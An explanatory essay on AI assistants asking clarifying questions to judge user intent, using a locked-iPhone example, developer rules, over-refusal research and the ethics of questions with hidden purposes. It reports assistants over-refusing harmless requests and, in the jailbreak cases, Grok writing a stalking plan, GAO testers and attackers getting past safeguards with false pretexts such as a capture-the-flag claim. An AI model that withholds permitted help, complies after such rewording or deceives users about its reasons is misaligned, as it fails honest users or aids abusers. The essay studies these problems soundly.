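# Clarifying Questions That Test a User's Intent, and What They Do to Trust

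## What it means to ask a question in order to judge intent

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude receive many requests that a harmless person and a dangerous one would word the same way. An assistant may respond with a clarifying question, which is any question it asks before answering because the request leaves something open. If the assistant uses the reply at least partly to judge whether the user means harm, the question is also an intent probe. Users usually see the question only as an attempt to give them a better answer, and often it is one.

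Suppose someone asks how to get into an iPhone without knowing the passcode. The same question, word for word, could come from an owner who has forgotten the passcode, an executor who is settling a dead relative's affairs and needs the papers and photographs on the phone, or a stalker who has a partner's phone.

The stalker is a realistic possibility. In *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020) studied five online forums where people discuss monitoring their partners, and describe harms that can end in violence. Such surveillance is hard to stop because the watcher already has the partner's trust and physical access to the phone. *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024) cites a US government survey in which 13.5% of women and 5.2% of men had been stalked by an intimate partner.

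The passcode question is a dual-use request, meaning that an answer would help both harmless and harmful projects. Software can also be dual-use. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) gives the example of "find my phone" apps, which can locate a lost phone or a partner. The stated purpose is what the sender says the information is for, and the assistant usually cannot check it. Treating the owner or the executor as a stalker is a false alarm, and refusing to help them as a result is over-refusal.

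The number of false alarms a cautious policy causes depends on the base rate, the share of people making a given request who intend harm. For *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) collected a decade of posts from a Reddit forum about stalking and extracted the questions about technology-facilitated abuse. Victims asked 2,797 of them, and 242, about 8% of the total, came from posts that showed abusive intent. An assistant that refused all these questions would turn away more than eleven from victims for each one from an abuser. The forum attracts victims, so the 8% can't be used to estimate how many people who ask a chatbot about a locked phone intend harm, but it suggests that victims can far outnumber abusers even where abuse is the topic.

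### What the assistant can do, and what a wrong guess costs

An assistant facing the passcode question can answer in full, refuse, give a partial answer, ask something, or demand proof of identity.

A full answer is harmless if the sender is the owner, but it gives practical help with surveillance if the sender is a stalker. The news site Futurism tested the chatbot Grok by asking how the questioner would stalk an ex if they were a stalker. Grok produced a plan in phases that named spyware services and suggested pretexts for getting hold of the target's device. The question stated the harmful purpose outright, so Grok's failure did not come from misjudging an unclear request, but its answer shows how much detail a compliant assistant can supply.

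Refusing requests that sound harmful can deprive harmless users of information they need. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) took 398 such requests, gave each an innocent purpose, and listed the information an innocent user would need, about 18 items per request. The first replies of 14 models covered between 10.5% and 37.6% of the items, depending on the model. When the requests stated their innocent purpose, coverage rose to between 25.1% and 72.1%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge and withheld it because they misread the user's intent. But some of the gain probably came from the stated purpose also showing the model which information the user wanted.

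This kind of partial answer is called a safe completion. The assistant gives the useful general part and leaves out the detail that would enable harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. Its predecessor, o3, had learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, and its choice depended on the wording. It gave the current and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge when the request was phrased as an engineering exercise, but refused when asked for the same figures more bluntly. The newer training scores the reply instead of the request. One grader rates safety from 0 to 1, another rates helpfulness on the same scale, and the reward is the product of the two, so an unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little.

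The phone example suits this approach unusually well. According to Apple's *If you forgot your iPhone passcode or your iPhone is disabled*, someone who forgets the passcode has to reset the phone, which erases its data. On recent versions, Apple also asks for the password to the owner's Apple Account. For a dead relative's account, Apple generally requires a death certificate and sometimes a court order, and even then it cannot remove a passcode without erasing the device. An assistant could explain all of this to any of the three senders. The explanation would help the owner get a working phone and tell the executor which documents to collect, but it would not help a stalker read the messages on the phone, because the reset erases them.

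Even so, the general part of an answer can do harm. Tabassum and colleagues point out that resetting a device, routine advice after an ordinary break-in, may destroy a stalking victim's evidence or alert the abuser. Vague answers aren't reliably safe either. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on dual-use requests from 115 sets, each of which also contains a harmless and a malicious version of the same task. An automated grader judged 58% of the high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of the direct ones. When a model first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that task concretely, the figure was 19%. The models chose how to treat each request, so the gap may partly reflect easier requests. Still, explaining how an owner resets a phone looks like a better pattern for a safe completion than describing in general terms how people get past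 passcodes.

Asking a clarifying question adds an exchange for the harmless user, and each further question adds another. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues separate clarifying, which they cap at three questions, from interrogating, which they consider irrational for a user to put up with. They address only ordinary vagueness, such as a question about whether an outfit suits an event. A stalker, however, can falsely reply "it's mine". The question may also show the stalker which reply the assistant would accept, which is leakage in the sense that it gives the user information about how the assistant judges requests.

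Proof of identity is harder to fake than a written claim. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that requires some users to show a physical government photo ID and possibly take a live selfie. The check rejects student cards, photocopies, digital driver's licences and blurred photos. For security work that could help attackers as well as defenders, OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks for identification and a professional use case, and concedes that this will not prevent all misuse. A locked-out phone owner may have no passport to hand, or may decline to show one over a forgotten passcode. An identity check also suits the phone case badly because a passport shows who the sender is but not whose phone it is, so a jealous husband could pass it too.

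### Four kinds of question

If the assistant does ask, a good deal depends on what it asks and what reason it gives.

| Kind of question | Sample wording | Use of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pure clarifying question | "Which model is it, and which version of iOS does it run?" | To pick the right steps |
| Disclosed probe | "Is the phone yours? If it belongs to someone else, there is less I can help with." | To pick the steps and decide how much to help, as the user can see |
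| Undisclosed probe | "Is it your own phone or a relative's? Then I can give you the right steps." | The same two uses, with only the first one mentioned |
| Pretext question | "Who set the passcode? The reset steps depend on it." | Only to judge the user |

The reason in the first row is valid because Apple's instructions vary with the model and the software version. The reason in the third row is also valid, because an owner needs the reset procedure and an executor needs the legal one. The pretext question tests the user's intent without saying so and gives a false reason for asking. The reset steps are the same whoever set the passcode, and the assistant would use the reply only to look for signs of a stalker.

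The undisclosed probe is the awkward case because the assistant tells the user nothing false. An assistant with no interest in anyone's motives might ask the same question, "is it your own phone or a relative's?" The question becomes a probe when the assistant uses the reply to judge intent, which the user cannot observe. Even "which model is it?" could become one if the assistant took hesitation as a sign that the user does not own the phone. A developer therefore cannot separate probes from ordinary questions by approving some wordings and banning others.

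### Judging without asking

An assistant can also judge a user's intent without asking a question, using what the conversation already contains. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes classifiers, programs that label requests as safe or harmful, which write down what the user literally wants, consider whether a harmful aim lies behind it, and then choose the label. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) applies the idea across separate conversations with "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can consult for a limited time. In OpenAI's internal tests, these measures improved the rate of safe responses by 52% in multi-conversation scenarios about harm to others. OpenAI also reports that users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the summaries, which is reassuring but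 doesn't measure how often the system raises false alarms. The system currently covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Screening can also accompany a friendly manner. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) assures users that the company assumes the best of them, and also describes its automated detection and human review.

Silent judgement avoids some of the trouble with asking. It takes none of the user's time, gives no misleading reason, and offers the stalker no question to study. But an owner whom the assistant misjudges never learns that it had a doubt they could have cleared up. The assistant may also be judging on very thin evidence. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked assistants to write messages justifying digital abuse, using 300 pairs of prompts that were identical except for how they described the victim.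 Two assistants, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused most such requests. When the victim was a wife or girlfriend instead of a stranger or slight acquaintance, failures to refuse became 4.4 times as common in one and 10.8 times as common in the other. Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose scenarios where refusals were already known to be unreliable, so the multiples do not describe everyday use, but their direction is worrying. If the same pattern held for locked phones, the words "my wife's phone" would make the assistant less cautious in the very situation that Tseng and colleagues describe.

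Rephrasing a request has a similar effect. Uppaal and colleagues tried five wordings of each dual-use request, and in a quarter of the sets a model gave safe answers to some wordings and unsafe answers to others. Asking the user a question replaces some of this guesswork with information, provided the user's answer is true.

### From ambiguous wording to possible lies

Research on clarifying questions began with search, where users had no reason to lie. People type short, vague queries, and a conversational system can return only a few results, so it needs to be surer of what they meant. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019) introduced Qulac, a collection of such queries with questions and replies, and found that asking improved the results, most of all for short and ambiguous queries. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) set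 a public challenge on when to ask and how to word the question, and counted a request as ambiguous if it had more than one possible answer. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) lists several later datasets built on the same plan, in which the system spots the ambiguity, asks for the missing information and then answers.

Language models have tended not to ask clarifying questions. Herlihy and colleagues classified 600 queries to chatbots and found that more than 23% lacked essential information, yet GPT-4 mostly answered anyway. They suspect this comes from training, in which people rate single replies and a reply that only asks a question looks unhelpful. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models that are now old. Most could identify the majority of ambiguous questions when told to look for ambiguity, but when simply given the questions, even the model that asked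 most often requested clarification only about 5% of the time. Newer models sometimes ask too much and sometimes too little. *LHAW* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked for needless clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models tended to ask for too little.

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes the ordinary use of a clarifying question. A user asks who won the US Open, the assistant asks "Which event?", the user says women's singles, and the assistant names Coco Gauff. Each possible reply corresponds to exactly one response, and the user gives the reply that fits what they meant. The only real difficulty is then deciding whether the question is worth the interruption. If one reading is far more likely than the rest, the assistant should answer without asking. Zhang and Choi estimate this by simulating the replies a user might give and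 measuring how widely they vary.

A tennis fan has reason to answer honestly, because lying about the event would get them the wrong champion. The passcode question reverses the incentive, because a stalker who tells the truth gets less help than one who says "it's mine" and receives the owner's instructions. Since the owner and the stalker give the same reply, it doesn't show which purpose the user has. The best response is also not simply the one the sender wants.

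Methods for training models to ask better questions rely on the same assumption. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a model for a question according to how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. This requires a known correct answer, which their training data supply. In the phone example there may never be one, because the conversation may end without anyone finding out who was holding the phone. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by stipulating that every user in their simulated conversations is harmless, which suits a study of over-refusal but excludes users who lie.

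When some users may lie, intent probes raise four questions that did not arise in research on ambiguous wording. Is it honest to ask a question when the user can see only one of its two purposes? How much does the question reveal about what the assistant finds suspicious? How much less useful do false answers make it? How does it affect the trust of the people asked, most of whom may only have forgotten a passcode?

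## What developers' rules say and how deployed assistants have behaved

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document which describes how ChatGPT and the company's other models should behave, includes a rule against intent probes. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant that if a user's intent is unclear and nothing else rules out an answer, it should usually presume good intentions and help. It should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" to decide whether to refuse.

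In OpenAI's example for this rule, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should give the formula, calculate the volume and add a short safety note. OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation, along with a reply that asks whether the user actually intends to build the bomb.

In a companion example, the user wants help building the same bomb and asks for the volume to buy enough explosives. The assistant should refuse to help with the bomb and also withhold the volume, even though the arithmetic is identical and appears in any geometry textbook. OpenAI reasons that helping someone who has announced an illicit aim would implicitly endorse it. The assistant should therefore take into account a bad intention that the user volunteers, without trying to uncover one.

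### How the rule developed

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced the first edition in May 2024, lists ten default behaviours. The first is to assume best intentions, and the second is to ask clarifying questions when necessary. The second applies only to live conversations in which the task is "markedly unclear". For example, if a user wants help writing a Valentine's card for their husband, the assistant should ask about shared memories instead of producing a generic, page-long message.

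The two defaults conflict when the doubt is about the sender rather than the card, because presuming good intentions is a reason not to ask. The announcement gave no guidance on that case.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already contained the bomb example and the ban on asking what users intend before deciding whether to help. The ban was worded as it is in the October edition. In September, the company reorganised the levels of authority that determine which instructions take precedence when two conflict. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the highest level became "Root", and nothing in a conversation can override a rule at that level. The October edition puts the ban at that level. On a plain reading, a garden-supply chain that runs its shop assistant on an OpenAI model could not instruct it to ask what customers plan to do with fertiliser before deciding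 whether to help.

OpenAI has since issued two more editions, in December 2025 and August 2026. Its notes on them describe new principles for teenage users, advice on handling false premises and a section on being clear about the assistant's limits. They list no change to the ban, though both sets of notes also mention unspecified small edits.

### Which questions the ban covers

OpenAI's ban depends on why the assistant asks. If someone is locked out of an iPhone, the assistant may ask "Is it your own phone or a relative's?" to choose between the reset procedure and the legal one, but not to decide whether to refuse. The ban applies even if the assistant discloses that it is testing the user's intent, so OpenAI can't be objecting only to concealment. OpenAI gives no reason for the ban in this passage, but in a neighbouring section it tells the assistant not to judge people whose requests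 have both acceptable and unacceptable readings.

The ban concerns questions that decide whether an assistant refuses or complies, but in September 2025 OpenAI moved the Model Spec towards safe completions, which do neither. An assistant might ask whose phone it is to choose between a general answer and a detailed one. The ban covers that question too if withholding the detail is a partial refusal, which it arguably is, but the text can be read either way.

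OpenAI's rules put some information off limits whatever the user says. For example, the assistant must not give exact quantities and temperatures for making methamphetamine, even for historical or educational purposes. Asking about the user's purpose would be pointless here, because no answer would allow the assistant to share those details.

Elsewhere, OpenAI readily allows its assistant to ask users why they want something. In one of its examples, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's personal mobile number. The assistant declines, then asks why the user wants to contact the mayor so that it can suggest an official channel. It withholds the number whatever the user replies, so the user gains nothing by lying. In the April 2025 edition, a user asks whether the assistant believes in affirmative action, and an approved reply offers a range of views and adds "Why do you ask?" This question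 is as direct as the forbidden one about the bomb, but the assistant doesn't use the answer to decide whether to refuse.

The assistant may also voice suspicion of someone other than the user. Suppose a user pastes in an article to summarise, and it ends with an instruction for the assistant to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. OpenAI wants the assistant to point out the instruction and ask whether the user wants it followed or whether it is malicious text that came with the article. This is close to a disclosed probe, because the user learns what the assistant has noticed and what it won't do until they reply. But the question casts doubt on the article rather than the user, which makes it much easier to ask politely.

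When the assistant suspects that a user may be suicidal, OpenAI has it act on that suspicion without asking. In one example, a user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and wants to know where to buy rope. The approved reply expresses concern and directs the user to a crisis line, without asking what the rope is for. A user who only needed to tie down a load would find this baffling, but OpenAI evidently prefers that mistake to overlooking someone who is suicidal.

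### What a stated purpose is worth

An assistant that never asks about intent still has to decide how to treat explanations that users volunteer. OpenAI's approach varies by subject.

OpenAI's rules say an assistant should list common shoplifting methods, without detailed instructions, for someone who asks about them and claims to run a small shop, but not for someone who asks for tips on getting away with shoplifting. OpenAI concedes that the first person may be lying and may use the list to steal. It treats this as misuse by a human, to be handled through its usage policies, rather than a fault in the assistant's behaviour.

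OpenAI treats political persuasion more strictly. In another example, a user describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two daughters and asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant should offer general arguments but no message tailored to him. OpenAI explains that anyone could get around its ban on targeted persuasion by "pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". The shopkeeper could be pretending too, but the rule is probably stricter here because a tailored political message is what a manipulator wants, whereas a list of shoplifting methods without instructions is of little use to a thief.

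OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a more general reason for fixed rules in such cases. An assistant has access only to the current interaction, which rarely reveals the user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the answer, and doesn't show what other safeguards exist. OpenAI therefore prefers to make many of these judgements in advance, so that similar requests get similar answers.

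Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgment. Its January 2026 constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, starts from the same problem, that Claude usually can't verify who is writing. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in the same context, and choose the response that would work best across the group. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to hurt others. Others are fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the rest is large.

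The decision therefore depends on the base rate as well as the size of the harm. A stated purpose can change the decision by changing the imagined group. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about maximum medication doses, and Claude may allow more latitude if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors. Stated ill intent, by contrast, can justify refusing help that Claude would normally give. If the assistant asks whose phone it is and the user replies "it's mine", the group narrows to everyone who would give that reply, including stalkers who would lie.

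The constitution also warns Claude against assuming bad intent on thin evidence and tells it to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It has no counterpart to OpenAI's ban on asking about intent.

### What users can find out

Neither the Model Spec nor the constitution tells users that a follow-up question may also be a safety check. ChatGPT users who read the Model Spec would learn that the assistant isn't supposed to ask such questions, while Claude users would find nothing specific about them in the constitution.

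Both companies set standards for openness once the assistant has decided not to help. Under the constitution, Claude should make clear that it is declining, though it need not explain why, and it must not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending to do its best. OpenAI requires the assistant to be explicit when it cannot carry out an instruction, and tells it not to quietly apply hidden instructions in a way that misleads the user, unless those instructions are explicitly confidential.

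That exception is fairly wide. OpenAI treats its unpublished policies and the model's hidden reasoning as privileged, and the assistant should not reveal them even in paraphrase. One justification is that a detailed policy on dangerous information may itself contain dangerous information. An assistant may therefore tell a user that it won't help without revealing the reasoning behind its refusal. These rules were clearly written for refusals and hidden instructions, and they hardly address an assistant's motives for asking a question. Whether they make it dishonest to test a user's intent without saying so is a separate matter.

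### What can follow from an answer

A user's answer to a follow-up question may, at the mildest, lead to a refusal or a less detailed reply. It can also change which model responds. In October 2025, OpenAI described a router that moves sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a model better suited to them. ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask, but someone who doesn't ask may not know that anything they wrote caused a switch.

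In discussing the shopkeeper, OpenAI notes that it may also take action against the account of someone who misuses an answer. The most serious consequence is a referral to the police. OpenAI forbids the assistant to enforce laws or morality, or to report people on its own initiative. But the company uses automated monitoring to find possible policy breaches, and after human review it may refer a case to law enforcement if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

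So the assistant is not supposed to investigate users, but the company reserves the right to do so using the same conversation, including any answers to friendly questions. Most people asked about a locked phone have no reason to fear the police, and the threshold for referral is high. Still, if a user replies sarcastically to a question that seemed to be about iOS versions, a reviewer could see the reply and take it seriously.

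### Whether models follow the rules

A rule in the Model Spec does not show that ChatGPT follows it. OpenAI usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it. Training may lag behind a new rule or teach a model something the rule forbids. Even a model that follows the rule in its training examples may behave differently in situations they did not cover.

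*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tracks the discrepancy between OpenAI's Model Spec and its models' behaviour, using test scenarios that cover as many of the document's statements as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI interprets the results as a real and broad improvement from older models to newer ones, but attributes a small part of the gain to judging old models by recent rules. The company's chart gives compliance by section, so a model could score well on the section about illicit behaviour and still occasionally ask users whether they plan to build a bomb.

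The published rule at least gives users grounds for complaint. OpenAI says it wants people to be able to tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and a ChatGPT user asked a question that obviously tests their intent can tell that it is a bug. An undisclosed test is harder to report because it looks like an ordinary question.

### The government's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, ran the best-known recent test of deployed assistants. In spring 2026 its staff posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get plans for attacks. GAO released the results on 18 November 2026.

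The investigators consulted experts and chose two scenarios, a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that GAO chose the four platforms based on usage statistics and randomly assigned each to a scenario. The results identify the platforms only as A to D.

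All four platforms produced a plan, two for each scenario, and each took less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the plans as feasible, based on the agency's own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information was not new, but the platforms combined it into a workable plan in hours, where GAO would have expected weeks or months.

In every case, the investigators' requests triggered the platforms' safeguards, and the platforms responded with measures such as refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. The investigators then got past these measures with well-known methods. None of GAO's example safeguards is a question about the user's purpose, and its summary does not name the methods used, so the tests offer no direct evidence on whether such a question would have worked. But it would have to stop people who carry on after a refusal, and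 they are unlikely to give up when asked a question they can answer with a plausible sentence.

The investigators tested each platform with only one scenario, so a difference between two platforms could come from the task. Their job also required persistence, and GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Their success in all four cases shows that a determined person can get past the safeguards, but not how often such people do or how many people give up at the first refusal.

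### Attackers who gave a false profession

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how attackers used Claude against about thirty organisations. It judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated and banned the accounts.

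Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a case even closer to the problem of intent probes. A user asked Gemini for help attacking a computer system, and Gemini refused. The user then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, an exercise in which people practise on systems set up for the purpose, and Gemini gave help that could be misused. The user went on to cite the contest in many later requests. Gemini had not asked anything, but the user learned which purpose it would accept by seeing it refuse and then help, and would have learned this sooner from a direct question.

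Both reports describe people the companies eventually caught, and neither indicates how many honest security workers truthfully gave the same explanations. They do show that skilled attackers already prepare a professional story, so asking them for one would hardly hinder them.

### Judging the content instead

One response is to give users' stated intentions less weight. The security company Irregular argues for this in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same thing. *Same Request, Different Outcome*, published by Irregular, compares two prompts that ask for identical actions but state different intentions. Three leading models refused the first and complied with the second, so a better description was enough to get help with the same work.

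Irregular proposes that developers decide such cases by the technical content of the request, weighing how much an answer would help an attack against how much it would help defence, in a way that others can audit. The assistant would answer requests that help defenders a lot and attackers little, and refuse those with the opposite balance, regardless of how brusquely the user explains the request or how respectable their employer sounds. Irregular also rejects bans on whole topics because they stop defenders from getting valuable help.

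Under such a policy, asking about intent serves almost no purpose, because users don't need to explain themselves and gain nothing by lying. OpenAI's methamphetamine rule already works this way. In its bomb examples, however, the assistant calculates a volume for one user and refuses to calculate the same volume for another because of what they said about it.

A content-based policy has difficulty with requests that have the same content but very different consequences. Help getting into a locked phone is useful to an executor and dangerous if given to a stalker, but the technical steps are the same. The policy has to treat both alike, by choosing an answer whose benefit to executors outweighs the risk from stalkers. GAO's finding raises another problem. If the danger comes from combining information that is already public, a policy that judges each message separately could approve every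 part of a plan. To prevent this, it would have to assess the messages together.

### Checking who is asking

The other alternative is to establish who the user is before the conversation begins. Verified access programmes reserve certain models or kinds of help for people the developer has approved. OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Both are for approved defenders working on systems they are explicitly authorised to test. OpenAI's *Changelog* recommends Daybreak Blue for most defensive work, including searching for vulnerabilities with general-purpose models. In November 2026 OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating vulnerabilities and checking that repairs work. Users must set up Daybreak before sending it their first request.

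Applicants to such a programme know that the developer is assessing them and roughly what depends on the result, so verified access is closer to a disclosed probe than to an undisclosed one. It also requires something harder to invent than a sentence of explanation, and approved users don't have to justify each request. It disadvantages people outside the programme, such as a student or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software, who may have good reasons for the same request but no employer to vouch for them.

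Approval doesn't remove the need to trust what users say. It can establish that someone works in security, but a professional may still use the model on a system they have no permission to access. Unless the developer checks each engagement separately, it has only the user's word that a particular test is authorised.

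## Whether a question with an undisclosed purpose is dishonest

An assistant might ask, "Is it your own phone or a relative's? Then I can give you the right steps." The reason it gives can be true even if it also uses the reply to look for signs of stalking. A user who learned this afterwards might still feel tricked. Whether that complaint is fair depends on what counts as dishonesty, and philosophers define lying much more narrowly than deceiving.

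### Lying needs a statement, deceiving does not

The traditional definition of lying, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is making a statement you believe is false to someone else, with the intention that they believe it. A question isn't a statement, so someone who only asks one can't be lying under this definition. Philosophers dispute much of the definition, including whether a liar must intend to deceive anyone, but Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?* describes wide agreement that a liar must assert something they don't believe.

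A person deceives by deliberately causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. People can do this without stating anything, for example by packing a bag as if for a holiday to catch a thief, wearing a wedding ring when unmarried, or asking a question. A trick that fools nobody is only an attempt to deceive, although a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. A question with an undisclosed purpose therefore can't deceive a user who guesses the purpose. It deceives a user who concludes that the assistant is asking only to choose the right steps, provided somebody meant the user to think so.

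It is hard to say who the deceiver would be. Both definitions assume a speaker with beliefs and intentions, and an assistant may have neither. The developer has both, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that people can lie through machines, as a customer does by entering false answers at a bank's cash machine. A developer that trained its assistant to give false reasons would be lying to users in much the same way. But an assistant might learn to give them in training without anyone having planned it. Nobody would then have intended to mislead the user, so on the traditional definition nobody would have deceived them. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan also count unintentional deception as deception. Their view seems more useful here, because the user's false belief is the same either way and the developer can correct the behaviour once it finds out.

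### Questions that contain a falsehood

A question can convey a claim without stating it. "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" takes for granted that John owns one, which linguists call a presupposition. The philosopher Andreas Stokke argues that a speaker who knowingly presupposes something false misleads people but doesn't lie. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (2021), Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues tested whether ordinary English speakers agree.

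In the first experiment, 471 people read ten short stories. In eight of them, someone used a question to plant a belief they knew to be false. For example, Anna texts her classmate Billy, who has been ill, to ask whether he has revised for a maths exam, because she wants him to believe in an exam that doesn't exist. The other two stories were controls, one with a plain lie and one with an honest statement. Some participants judged only whether the speaker had lied, while others also judged whether the speaker had misled or deceived the listener. Among those who answered yes or no, between 72% and 97% said the speaker had lied, depending on the story and on which judgements they made. Also asking whether the speaker had misled or deceived the listener made little difference.

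To check whether people simply call every trick a lie, Viebahn and colleagues gave 214 new participants four of the questions, four answers that were true but misleading, and four deceptive acts, such as a crêpe seller in London putting on a French accent. Participants who judged only lying called the questions lies 93% of the time, the misleading answers 50% and the deceptive acts 44%. Those who could also use the milder labels called the misleading answers lies about 39% of the time, but their rate for the questions was hardly different. A third experiment found that people rated a falsehood only slightly less of a lie in a question than in a plain statement, and a fourth extended the result to commands, exclamations and wishes.

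This applies most directly to pretext questions, such as "Who set the passcode? The reset steps depend on it." The second sentence is a false statement, so it meets the traditional definition of a lie whether or not questions can be lies. A developer might try to avoid this by moving the falsehood into the question: "Do you need the steps for a passcode you set yourself, or the ones for a passcode somebody else set?" This version states nothing, but it presupposes two sets of steps when there is only one. Stokke would call it misleading, but the experiments suggest that most users would call it a lie. The stories in those experiments made that judgment easier, though, by spelling out what the speaker intended.

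The undisclosed probe contains no falsehood about phones, so if it misleads, it misleads about the asker's reasons. Viebahn and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of insincerity, which also includes asking after someone's family without caring about the answer, but they didn't test it. The closest comparison is probably the misleading answers they did test. In one story, a physical therapist who knows that a woman's son has just died tells her, truthfully, that he saw him yesterday, happy and healthy. Participants were split on whether such answers were lies but clearly judged them misleading and deceptive. The probe's "Then I can give you the right steps" is also true and also lets the listener draw a false conclusion. Participants might be more lenient towards it, though, since a mistake about why an assistant asked something is far less serious than a mistake about whether one's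 son is alive.

Showing that the probe isn't a lie may not help its defenders much. Many philosophers think lying is at least sometimes worse than misleading, but others, including Bernard Williams and Jennifer Saul, disagree.

### What a question implies about the asker

The philosopher John Searle proposed a sincerity condition for questions. As Flamini (2026) explains it in *On asking*, asking is an attempt to get someone to answer, and the attempt is sincere if the asker wants the answer. Searle also distinguished real questions, where the asker wants to find out the answer, from exam questions, where the asker wants to find out whether the other person knows it.

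By this standard, even the pretext question is sincere, because an assistant checking whether the user is a stalker can use the answer to who set the passcode. The standard is therefore too weak to identify questions with a hidden purpose. Flamini discusses a similar case from a survey by Lani Watson. Sarah knows that a rude colleague hasn't read the minutes of last week's meeting. To expose him, she asks what he thought of a suggestion made at the meeting. In the survey, 62% of participants said that this was a question, and Flamini argues that it can be a sincere one, because Sarah wants the others in the room to start wondering about the answer. Her colleague might fairly complain about being ambushed, but he couldn't deny that she had asked a real question.

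Searle's contrast between real and exam questions is more helpful. Gaszczyk (2023), in *Interrogatives, inquiries, and exam questions*, argues that exam questions have their own rules. The examiner already has access to the answer and asks to put the candidate's answer on record. If a friend asks when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, one can reply "44 BC, I think, but don't take my word for it." In an exam, the examiner would ignore the hedge and mark the date wrong. Candidates know from the setting that they are in an exam, so they answer carefully.

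An assistant that asks whose phone it is to probe a user's intent assesses the reply much as an examiner would, although unlike an examiner it doesn't already know the answer. The reply also stays on record. A user who takes the question for ordinary conversation will answer loosely, perhaps with a joke about a husband's secrets. That user is acting on a false belief about the rules of the exchange, which seems closer to what is wrong with undisclosed probes than anything in the definition of lying.

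Some probes are exam questions, meaning the asker already has the answer. Suppose a user wrote earlier that the phone was his wife's, and the assistant asks again whose phone it is to see whether his story changes. Gaszczyk points out that asking an ordinary question when you know the answer can mislead the listener into thinking you don't. The repeated question therefore misleads the user about both what the assistant knows and why it is asking.

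### Three tests

The definitions leave the undisclosed probe in doubt. Three practical tests separate the kinds of question more clearly.

| Kind of question | Does it create a false belief about why the assistant asks? | Would some users answer differently if told? | Could the developer announce the practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure clarifying question | No | No | Yes |
| Disclosed probe | No | The question tells them | Yes |
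| Undisclosed probe | In users who assume the stated reason is the only one | Yes | In general terms |
| Pretext question | Yes | Yes | Only at a high cost to trust |

A stalker would answer differently if told the question's purpose, but so would some honest people. Consider a man whose wife is in hospital and has asked him to unlock her phone. When the assistant asks whose phone it is, he says only "my wife's", because he thinks it is choosing between sets of instructions. If he had known that it was deciding whether to trust him, he would have mentioned the hospital. Because the purpose is concealed, he loses the chance to clear up a suspicion he doesn't know about.

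A developer can't dismiss this objection by saying that users would answer the same way if they knew the question's purpose. If that were true, hiding the purpose wouldn't help catch stalkers, and the only reason left to hide it would be tact.

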